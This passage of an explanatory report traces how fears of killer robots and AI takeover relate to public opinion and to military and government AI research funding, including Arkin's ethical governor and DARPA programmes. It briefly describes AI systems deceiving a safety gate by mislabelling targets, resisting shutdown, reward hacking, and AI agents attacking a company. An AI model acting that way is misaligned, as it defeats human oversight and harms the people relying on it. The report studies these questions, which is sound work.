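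Only 7 per cent of people who received no further information preferred the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and his colleagues told other groups how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents. When the risk was equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When the piloted drone was somewhat riskier, the odds rose about another tenfold. These ratios imply that support rose from 7 per cent to roughly 13 per cent, and then to around 60 per cent. Support did not rise significantly further when the autonomous drone was much safer, so a sizeable minority wanted a human pilot even if more civilians would die.

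People evidently assume that autonomous drones make more mistakes than piloted ones. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents who received no figures put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. That belief explains only part of the aversion, because respondents who thought the risks were about equal still tended to choose the piloted drone.

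Legal responsibility affected support for the autonomous drone less than campaigners might expect. One group read that officers in the chain of command would be held responsible for unlawful deaths, and this did not increase support. In a third survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it harder to assign legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it.

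The evidence on human dignity is weaker because it rests on a correlation. A month after the experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the same people questions about dignity, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People with stronger concerns about dignity were less likely to prefer the autonomous drone, though many still preferred it when it was more accurate. In the third survey, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of dying, while 41 per cent thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical.

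The result on accidents matters most for research funding. Because fear falls when error rates fall, testing and assurance can address it, and a military research office can ask for both in a solicitation. The experiment probably overstates how well this would work, since respondents had to accept the error rates as true. Outside a survey, the armed forces would have to persuade people to believe their tests. Rosendorf and his colleagues suggest that films may help explain why people expect robots to run out of control, but they did not test this.

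### What happens when people watch a robot film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, or a time-machine comedy with no robots. The students then answered questions about humanoid robots that care for the elderly, and did so again about two weeks later.

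The robot film made students' idea of what such robots could do clearer by about one point on a five-point scale, and the effect lasted the two weeks. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel that the robots fitted their own lives and principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues take these links as evidence that science fiction makes new technology more acceptable. But students who had seen the film were not significantly more willing to use a robot than the others. The difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of roughly half a point in either direction.

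A clearer picture of a robot nurse may have attracted some students and repelled others, so that the two effects cancelled out. Or 56 people may be too few to detect a modest effect. Only the choice of film was random, so the later links in the chain are correlations. The experiment therefore shows that a film can teach people what a technology is, but not whether it changes what they want. The film was also gentle, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous human arrogance might have produced more negative results.

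### Campaigners who use the films and campaigners who avoid them

Films can matter to a campaign even if they don't change the average citizen's mind. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and observed events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. She cites two 2014 posts by the campaigner Mary Wareham. Wareham titled one, on the coalition's website, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and in the other, for Human Rights Watch, she warned that science fiction may become reality. She was using a film's release to get attention for a position her coalition already held, much as the asteroid scientists could in 1998. Supporters of the weapons also use the films, to dismiss their opponents as scaremongers.

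Some people who worry about losing control of AI have decided that frightening stories are a poor way to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that years of warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, so they would presumably have welcomed evidence that the warnings worked.

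An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though they did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24.

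Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Films could in principle supply the missing experience. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help audiences picture a machine takeover, but argue that they also make it look like fantasy. If so, Hollywood may have made the serious argument harder to believe. The message test doesn't check any of these explanations. It also only ranks messages against each other, so the theme in last place might still persuade some people, and choosing a message in a survey takes much less effort than calling a member of Congress.

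The 2026 polls neither confirm nor refute the paper. Large majorities were concerned about human survival, but concern does not always lead to action, and the AI issue that candidates built campaigns around was local data centres. However, in the judgement of one advocate, Wiblin, two events did the most to build support for action in Congress. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction, resigned. If Wiblin is right, the risk of losing control of AI can persuade politicians to act once there has been a real incident.

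### What is left of the claim about Hollywood

The evidence gives little support to the idea that films frighten the public into demanding policy. The fear is real, but most people rank extinction below jobs and hacking, and on the one survey question that was repeated, fear rose only among liberals. Reminding people of killer robots doesn't change the average opinion of autonomous weapons, but telling them which weapon kills fewer civilians changes it a great deal. Public fear probably won't subside when the films go out of fashion.

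But these experiments are about drones and care robots, and Young and Carpenter's appeared in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. None of them tests whether a film can make someone fear losing control of a highly capable AI system. People have less direct experience with such systems, so fiction could plausibly influence them more.

Films may also influence a few decision-makers more than they influence the public, as *WarGames* probably influenced Reagan. Young and Carpenter found their effect among devoted fans, who are only a few per cent of the population. That is too few to swing a national poll, but a few such fans among the people who write solicitations could affect a research agenda. Testing this would require running the same experiment on programme managers instead of the public.

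## How have armed forces answered the fear of killer robots?

No experiment has tested whether fear of killer robots influences programme managers. But the American armed forces have paid for research on the ethics of combat robots since 2006, and many of the people involved wrote down their reasons, which mostly concern the laws of war, testing and trust. Some also mention a machine uprising, usually because fear of one might turn the public against military robots, and only occasionally because they see an uprising as a danger in itself.

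### The Navy's 2008 report

In December 2008 three researchers at California Polytechnic State University finished a report of more than 100 pages for the Office of Naval Research. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) covers 24 problems with military robots, from soldiers' consent to the militarisation of space. One of the 24, "Robots running amok", takes up two paragraphs.

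They wrote that a robot might break free by learning, by building other robots without its constraints, through a malfunction or programming error, or by being hacked. They did not expect robots to manufacture other robots or outgrow their programmed morality "for quite some time". Hacking worried them more, since an enemy who captured a robot might soon be able to reprogram it to attack its owners. A kill switch is the obvious remedy, but it gives the enemy one more thing to exploit.

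Lin and colleagues considered it more urgent that robots learn to tell fighters from civilians. Insurgents dress as civilians, and a robot would also have to recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. They wanted lawyers to settle who is responsible when a robot kills the wrong person. A semi-autonomous South African cannon had already malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Congress had told the Pentagon to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues feared that a rush to meet these deadlines would put badly tested machines in the field. They suggested early limits, such as using armed robots only in zones that civilians had left, or letting them fire only at weapons and other machines.

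Lin and colleagues mentioned the *Terminator* films when discussing the precautionary principle, which in this context meant slowing or halting research until someone had dealt with its possible catastrophes. They rejected a halt because most of the dangers did not seem imminent, but said they might reconsider one day.

Another passage in the report is closer to today's worries about AI. Lin and colleagues reject the common belief that a robot can do only what its programmers told it to do. They reply that teams write programs with millions of lines of code, and no member of the team knows the whole program. Learning makes the problem worse, because if designers could predict what a robot would learn, they would program it that way from the start. This is a reason to worry about a machine that has no malice, and Lin and colleagues use it to argue for long testing.

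News outlets linked the report to the Terminator films. Cal Poly (2009) released the report on 2 February with a press release that listed topics from accidental deaths to robot rights, but not a rebellion. Two weeks later, Leo Lewis covered it in The Times of London. *Military's Killer Robots Must Learn Warrior Code* (2009) warned of "untold atrocities at their steely hands" and said the report discussed "a Terminator-style scenario". According to the blog post *Military Robots* (2009), Lewis also wrote that The Times had "obtained" the report, although the university had already published it. Fox News ran a similar story under a headline about experts warning of a "'Terminator'-Style Military-Robot Rebellion".

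Neither outlet made the scenario up, and Lewis's "warrior code" fairly describes one of the report's proposals, to give robots the character traits of a good soldier. But a reader of the headlines would conclude that the experts expected a rebellion. The experts thought the film version was far in the future and worried more about a robot shooting the wrong person.

Lin and colleagues are also unusually frank in the report about public fear as a reason for doing the research. They list seven forces behind military robots and the need for an ethics to guide them. The first is military usefulness and the seventh is public perceptions. Under the seventh, they name nine films and observe that robots threaten ethics or human survival in nearly all such stories. They wanted to avoid a backlash like the one against genetically modified food, and in their closing sentence they urge people to face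 the ethical questions before "irrational public fears or accidents" derail research. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) kept the passages on films and on robots running amok almost unchanged when they turned the report into a book chapter, *Robots in War*.

This resembles Philip Bond's argument that the nanotechnology industry should deal with ethical worries for business reasons. But Lin and colleagues were grantees explaining why their subject mattered, and the Navy may have had other reasons for funding them. If fear of a backlash was common in the Pentagon, the planners did not share it. Lin and colleagues point out that the Defense Department's 25-year plan for unmanned systems, published in 2007, does not contain the word "ethics".

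### How the ethical governor decides

The Army started earlier than the Navy and wanted software as well as a report. Ronald Arkin's three-year project began in 2006 with a contract from the Army Research Office, which pays for basic research. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) lists two objectives: to survey soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the public about lethal robots, and to build an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its orders. The final report lists a small staff: Arkin at a tenth of his time, three graduate students at half of theirs, and one undergraduate.

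The survey shows that the Army was paying to find out what people would accept, and not only what the law required. In it, 59 per cent of respondents thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. (The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figure doesn't describe the general public.)

The best-known part of the software is the "ethical governor", which Arkin named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running at a safe speed. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out, and it can block any proposed use of lethal force.

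1. Before the mission, programmers write the rules as logical statements. A prohibition might forbid attacks near a cultural landmark, and an obligation might require the robot to attack armed vehicles in a certain zone. The laws of war go into a long-term memory that nobody can change without a second person's permission. The orders for a particular mission go into a short-term memory.
2. During the mission, the robot's controller proposes an action, such as firing at a truck.
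3. The sensors attach a label to the target, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the label is. The software combines this with maps and other data to produce simple statements, for example that the target is near a landmark.
4. The governor checks the prohibitions. If the proposed action would break even one, the governor vetoes it.
5. It then checks the obligations. If no obligation requires lethal force, it vetoes the action as well, so the robot may not shoot just because nothing forbids it.
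6. If the proposal has survived, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least damage to its surroundings. It tries less powerful weapons if the damage would be too great, and holds fire if none is acceptable.

After a veto, the governor reports which rule stood in the way, so that the robot or its commander can make another plan. The whole test fits on one line:

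$$\text{fire} \iff (\lambda \ge \tau)\ \wedge\ \neg(F_1 \vee \dots \vee F_n)\ \wedge\ (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_m)\ \wedge\ D$$

Here $\lambda$ is the certainty that the target is a combatant, and $\tau$ is the minimum certainty commanders set before the mission. Each $F$ is true if the action would break a prohibition, each $O$ is true if an obligation applies, and $D$ is true if some available weapon keeps the damage acceptable. A person must also authorise lethal force and accept responsibility for it beforehand.

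Suppose that a drone has orders to attack armed trucks in a valley, that the certainty threshold $\tau$ is 0.9, and that one rule forbids attacks within 100 metres of a mosque. The drone detects a truck and labels it a combatant vehicle with a certainty of 0.95, which is above the threshold. But the truck is 80 metres from the mosque, so the governor blocks the attack. Ten minutes later the truck is 300 metres away, so no rule forbids the attack and the drone's orders require it. The drone's bomb would also wreck a house, so the governor selects a small missile instead, and the drone fires it.

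### Where the governor fails

The governor can follow every rule and still kill the wrong people, because it relies on sensor data. Suppose the truck is carrying wedding guests who are firing rifles into the air. If the drone labels it a combatant vehicle with a certainty of 0.95, the calculation comes out the same as before. Even if the certainties are accurate, one in twenty trucks with that score will be harmless, and the certainties are least likely to be accurate in places unlike those where engineers tested the sensors. A bad map causes a similar failure. If nobody has marked the mosque, the software never records that the truck is near it, and the prohibition has no effect.

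Arkin acknowledged this dependence. He treated accurate target identification as a major assumption of his research and expected other engineers to achieve it eventually. He therefore assumed a solution to one of the problems that Lin and colleagues considered most urgent.

Conflicting rules cause a different kind of failure. If the truck stops beside the mosque and starts shooting at a convoy that the drone has orders to protect, the obligation requires an attack and the prohibition forbids it. The governor always puts prohibitions first, so the drone doesn't defend the convoy. Under the laws of war, however, a mosque can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, so a lawyer might well have approved the shot. Programmers could add an exception, but then the drone would have to recognise military use of a religious building, which is harder than measuring a distance.

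Some rules also can't be programmed without a numerical threshold, which the law doesn't provide. Lin and colleagues asked whether a robot may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will also die. Rules of engagement that tell soldiers to minimise harm to civilians don't set a limit, but soldiers can use their judgement.

There are also cases that nobody thought of. For example, the truck might be carrying chlorine upwind of a town. If no rule covers chemicals and the damage estimate includes only the explosion, the governor will approve the attack. A person might notice the hazard sign on the truck even without orders about chlorine.

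Arkin added other parts to deal with some of these failures. One imitates guilt by restricting the robot's use of weapons after an attack does more damage than it predicted. Another warns operators about their responsibility before a mission. Both are sensible, though the first takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) quotes Arkin calling his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

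None of this addresses loss of control, where a capable system resists correction. The governor depends on the rest of the robot to send it honest proposals and never try to bypass it. That was reasonable for the robots of 2009, which did not plan well enough to deceive anyone. But a system that could deliberately mislabel a target would pass every check.

It is also unclear whether the Army ever used the governor. When the journalist Hyman asked, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback", though the Defense Department kept talking to him. While the Army was paying for this research to restrain autonomous weapons, another part of it was asking companies to consider building them. Course slides from Tufts University quote a 2007 Army solicitation, which Arkin had cited, for systems that would leave the final decision on a target to a human operator. The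 solicitation added, "Fully autonomous engagement without human intervention should also be considered".

### The directive and the "Terminator conundrum"

Some people in the armed forces did think about how to keep control of robots. Around 2010 a journalist interviewed dozens of military officials, robot designers and ethicists, including Werner Dahm, the Air Force's former chief scientist. The article, excerpted in Longreads' *The Terminator Scenario*, describes two projects, one to make machines more intelligent and autonomous and one to keep control of them. The journalist thought that people should worry at least as much about the second project failing as Dahm did about the first succeeding. In this version of the scenario, people gradually hand over control through a long series of reasonable decisions, without anyone building a malevolent machine.

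The Defense Department issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test weapons realistically and minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Senior officials must approve most new weapons that choose their own human targets, both before development and before use.

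The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass the reviews, and the "appropriate" human judgement it requires can be very little in some circumstances. News reports have often wrongly described it as a ban on killer robots, or as a rule that a person must approve every shot.

The directive refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The Pentagon was thinking of hackers and captured robots, the same near-term danger that Lin and colleagues had identified. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes software errors, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", but not a machine with its own reasons to resist an operator.

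Human Rights Watch published its first big report against killer robots two days before the Pentagon issued the directive. Officials had been working on the text for much longer than that, so it was not a reply to the report, though they may have expected the campaign. The directive did not fund research, but it created a need for some, because a developer who must prove that a weapon behaves as intended needs methods for proving it.

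The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose surveys Charli Carpenter had disputed, was then running the office that directed the revision. The new version kept the basic structure but set up a working group to help with the reviews and required weapons to comply with the ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in 2020. One of these principles requires systems to be "governable", meaning roughly that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. This principle comes closest of anything in the policy to answering the fear of losing control.

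By 2016 senior Pentagon officials had started to refer to the Terminator films. In January that year General Paul Selva, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke at the Brookings Institution about the "Terminator conundrum", the question of what happens when artificial intelligence directs a machine that can kill. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, was then promoting a strategy that relied heavily on autonomous machines. He told The New York Times that year that people were very afraid of "killer robots and Skynet", but that this was not how the Pentagon pictured the future. He envisaged people and machines working in teams, with people making the decisions to kill, though he said a rival might be more willing to hand those decisions to machines.

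Work treated the fear as a misunderstanding that he had to correct. Selva took it more seriously. At a Senate hearing in July 2017, he argued for keeping the ethical rules of war to avoid unleashing "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". Here a serving decision-maker publicly cited loss of control, but there is no clear example of a resulting change in research funding or topics, and the research he might have inspired was already under way.

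In 2016 DARPA also solicited proposals for a programme called Explainable AI, this time to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. Whatever the public thinks of robots, military funders have to worry that soldiers will trust a machine too little to use it, or so much that they let it shoot at the wrong target.

### What the 2014 grant paid for

The Navy's $7.5 million grant went to a team from Tufts, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Brown, Yale and Georgetown. The team asked whether a robot could have "moral competence", which they defined roughly as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the norms people share.

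Their announcement used the example of a robot medic that has orders to take urgently needed medicine to a field hospital. On the way, it finds a Marine with a broken thigh bone and has to decide whether to stop. If it does, it may have to pull the leg straight to prevent fatal bleeding, so it also has to decide whether it is allowed to cause him severe pain.

Arkin's governor can only veto lethal force, so it wouldn't help this robot medic, which has to choose between two ways of helping. Selmer Bringsjord, who led the work at Rensselaer, proposed two stages. The robot would first check every decision very quickly with simple logic, and if that check revealed a moral problem, it would start slower, more careful reasoning. The design saves computing time, but the second stage can't correct a problem that the first one misses.

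The example also shows how little the Skynet headlines resembled the work. The medic has no gun, and it has two duties but time for only one. This is close to the solicitation's example of casualty evacuation. The project did not set out to study loss of control, though its later paper on robots that reject orders addresses one aspect of it.

### ASIMOV, CLARA and AI Forge

DARPA named its next programme on the subject after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer who invented three laws meant to make robots safe and then wrote stories about how they go wrong. The agency's Strategic Technology Office issued the solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, in January 2024.

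ASIMOV's researchers are supposed to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a future use of an autonomous system would be and how ready a given system is to handle it, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV*. They are not trying to build a conscience. Attacking a lone tank in a desert should get a low difficulty score, for example, and attacking one in a crowded market a high one. A commander could then refuse to send a machine into a situation harder than any it had passed in testing.

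DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. One of them, worth $8 million, went to COVAR, a company in Virginia, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The programme is supposed to produce an "ethical autonomy language" that lets testers describe a scenario and say how hard it is. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the planned scores to Technology Readiness Levels, a 1970s scale that engineers still use to rate how close an invention is to working. He says the programme will last 24 months, in two phases.

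Even that one contract is slightly bigger than the 2014 Navy grant, and COVAR has far less time to spend the money. ASIMOV also addresses a weakness of the ethical governor, because testing a machine in many scenarios might reveal that it misidentifies trucks or has no rule about chlorine. The tests cannot cover every case, though, and officers may treat a high score on the scale as proof that a machine is ethical, when it shows only that the machine did well on the scenarios the testers wrote.

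The programme's stated aim mentions ethical difficulty and readiness but not loss of control. A test for "governable" behaviour could still measure something close to it, such as whether a drone returns when its operator cancels an attack.

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which DARPA opened to applicants in early 2026, is further from the ethics of war. Researchers are to combine machine learning, which finds patterns in data but is hard to check, with automated reasoning, which works through explicit rules and can show each step. DARPA wants AI systems whose conclusions people can verify, a goal it calls high assurance. Like Arkin's approach, CLARA uses logic to constrain a less predictable component, but Arkin put the logic at the end as a gate, while CLARA's researchers are supposed to build it into the system. Someone who fears losing control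 of AI would want this research, and so would an engineer who has never thought about that and needs a reliable logistics planner.

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended a similar partnership, in which DARPA would lead a programme with the foundation and the Commerce Department's testing centre on how AI models work inside, how to control them, and how to protect them from attack. AI Forge is probably related to this recommendation, given who runs it. Although the plan mentions control, it justifies the research by saying that even developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes such models hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. This concern about reliability would hold even if nobody feared that a model might escape.

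The military funders' reasons have therefore changed less than the technology. In 2009 Arkin's project was about staying within the laws of war, and in 2026 DARPA asks for systems that people can verify. Public fear is easiest to find in what Lin and colleagues wrote for the Navy and in Work's remarks to a journalist. It is much harder to find in solicitations, perhaps because they are written to tell researchers what to build.

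### Does ethics research make the weapons acceptable?

Critics say that this research helps the armed forces more than it helps civilians, because an official who wants to build autonomous weapons can point to the ethicists the military pays and go ahead. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield and later a leading campaigner against killer robots, was making this argument by 2007. In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he complained that the military's view of AI was "based on science fiction". He meant that fiction had led officers to expect too much of the machines, which could not tell a civilian from a soldier.

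To their credit, Lin and colleagues, who were ethicists paid by the Navy, included the charge in their list of 24 problems. They answered that armed forces have real reasons to solve these problems, and that outsiders could easily detect a sham by checking how much money the research gets and whether anyone follows its advice. They also conceded that outsiders might detect it too late for people the robots had already harmed.

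By the first of their tests, the armed forces do not look very committed. A few million dollars here and there is tiny compared with what the Pentagon spends on autonomous weapons and vehicles. The second test is harder to apply. The directive requires the kind of testing that Lin and colleagues wanted, but it came four years later, and there is no evidence that officials took the idea from them. Arkin's account of handing in his work and hearing little back is consistent with a sham, but also with ordinary basic research, much of which is never used.

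Arkin's own defence starts from how people behave in war. The Army's surgeon general surveyed American troops in Iraq in 2006, and about 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines admitted to mistreating civilians when it wasn't necessary. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Arkin argues that a robot might do better than human troops while still far from perfect, because it doesn't panic or take revenge. In that case, refusing to do the research would lead to more civilian deaths. He has also supported a moratorium on using such weapons until they meet that standard, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was helping to justify their immediate use.

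This is a good reply to people who object to the research on principle, but a weaker one to Sharkey. The robot's advantage over human soldiers depends on identifying people correctly, and the ethical governor is designed on the assumption that it already has. If a robot mistakes a wedding for a militia, its calm doesn't make it better than a nervous soldier who can tell the difference. An official could also truthfully announce that a weapon has an ethical governor, and most listeners would assume that the weapon makes fewer mistakes about targets, although the governor does nothing to prevent them.

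The charge is fairer against research on moral reasoning than against testing. Research on moral reasoning mostly produces a better account of what a robot ought to do, while testing can produce a result that the funder won't like, such as an error rate too high for the weapon to enter service. ASIMOV could do this if DARPA publishes the scores and commanders have to act on them.

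## How did warnings about superintelligence become government research programmes?

Warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, are easier to trace in the records of civilian funders than in those of the armed forces. In 2016 a White House research plan quoted an open letter from AI researchers, and in 2023 two European leaders repeated an expert warning about human extinction almost word for word. These quotations show that someone in government had read the warnings, but not that the warnings changed what governments funded. Some of the funding predates the quotations.

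### The 2015 letter and Elon Musk's grants

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held an AI conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Galef (2015) reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* that the institute published an open letter on 11 January.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its signatories thought AI might help end disease and poverty, and they asked for research on avoiding "potential pitfalls". Their central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This mild wording probably explains why people with such different views signed it. They included Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book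 *Superintelligence* had popularised the argument that humans could lose control of AI. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI also signed, though both have publicly rejected fears of a machine takeover.

Four days later Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work on AI, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* page carried a headline about him paying "to keep AI from going full Skynet". Musk said he agreed with leading AI researchers that safety was important. He had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, according to a review of academic papers on the subject by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), so the letter probably gave him an occasion to act on a fear he already had.

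The first grants, about $7 million for 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants, came out in July 2015, the week *Terminator Genisys* opened. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, saying that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues". One of the projects Kumar describes was explicitly about superintelligent systems. Others were about machines that learn what people prefer by watching them, machines that explain their decisions, and keeping people in control of weapons. Tom Dietterich, who led the main American society of AI researchers, received a grant to study how an AI system could behave cautiously when it meets something its designers didn't anticipate.

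Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety work, contributed $1,186,000 to this round. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015). In 2018, another $2 million of Musk's money went to ten grants on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018). AGI is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks.

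The link between the warning and the money is unusually clear here because Musk publicly gave his reason when he made the pledge. But he could decide alone, and a government programme needs many more people to agree.

### What the White House took from the warnings in 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four workshops on AI and later asked the public for advice. The federal government was then spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. While the workshops were under way, Brundage and Bryson (2016) noted in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* that much of this money came from defence and intelligence agencies and paid for fairly general-purpose work.

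Excerpts from the replies appear in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics:

- scalable oversight, or keeping a system on course when people can rarely check its work
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped
- reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective destructively
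- value learning, or working out what users want without asking them

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public money so that researchers could start early. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI were based on a misunderstanding of the technology, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios left to novels and debating clubs. Stephen Smith, replying for Dietterich's society, reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but he also wanted the government to fund a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Officials could therefore have dismissed Bostrom and still found respectable scientists asking for safety research.

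The White House published two documents that October. In the first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a government committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the best near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the line about current policy, and Mlot's *White House* (2016) ran under a headline telling readers not to worry about killer robots. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, guessed that officials had played down AI's importance to avoid alarming the public.

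The second document set out what agencies should research. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) quotes the 2015 letter in its chapter on ethics, in a passage about deciding what good behaviour means for each use of AI. The safety chapter instead cites the research paper behind the letter and ends with a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". That paragraph notes that AI systems may one day rewrite their own software, and calls for research on systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, value learning, and values that survive self-modification.

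That paragraph took the technical problems from the warnings and left out the reason for worrying about them. It doesn't mention extinction. Nor does it include interruptibility, the topic closest to the fear of a machine that resists being switched off. (The plan also cites Ronald Arkin's work on the ethical governor as one way to make AI behave ethically, so the military and civilian lines briefly met.)

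Jason Matheny may have helped bring the idea into government. He directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan. He had worked at Bostrom's institute and in 2007 had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. No public record shows who wrote the paragraph.

The influence on the plan's text is therefore well documented, but the influence on spending isn't, because the paragraph set no budget and each agency chose what to fund. The committee also reasoned that sensible policy is almost the same with or without the fear. If that is right, most of the safety research that followed could have happened anyway. President Obama was similarly relaxed. He mentioned talking to people like Musk and thought there was some prudence in watching for signs of general AI, but he told his national security team to worry more about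 near-term dangers.

### Britain in 2021 and Washington's update

The UK government went further in its public statements. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in 2021, says that the government takes the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It promises that the Office for AI will coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and says that the national research programme's existing emphasis on AI theory will support safety. It commits no new money to the risk. Counting theory research as safety work looks like relabelling what was already planned, although the strategy does show that AGI was on the government's agenda a year before ChatGPT.

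The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among the long-term risks that need more research. The passage describes hardly any methods for that research, unlike the 2016 plan, which described methods without naming the danger.

NITRD, the body that coordinates federal computing research, dates the update to 23 May 2023, a week before the best-known warning about extinction, so that warning cannot have prompted it. In March, the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That was early enough to have prompted the update, but government plans usually take longer than two months to write.

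### The extinction statement and two speeches

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom had made the argument in a book of several hundred pages, but the statement was short enough to quote in a speech. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

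Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it on 13 September in her annual address to the European Parliament. She proposed a global panel of experts on AI modelled on the one for climate change, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). The research resource she offered that day had a different purpose, which was to let AI start-ups train their models on the EU's high-performance computers, as reported in Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance*.

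Bareis and colleagues cite her speech as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions". They also mention that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of extinction, later chaired a Commission working group, and that the Center for AI Safety helped write a Californian AI safety bill. Bengio's appointment suggests that he had access to policymakers, but the governor vetoed the bill, and none of these examples involves a research budget.

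On 26 October British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the statement and announced that the government would establish an AI safety institute, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics or nuclear* (2023). Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) reported that he also raised the possibility of "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence. Yet in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak opened by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that he also said the risks were nothing to lose sleep over, and it quoted experts who wanted more attention to the harm AI was already doing.

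### Britain's £100 million

The British government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, five weeks before the extinction statement. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The taskforce was then meant to help Britain build its own capability and to spread safe, reliable AI through the economy. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In April he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

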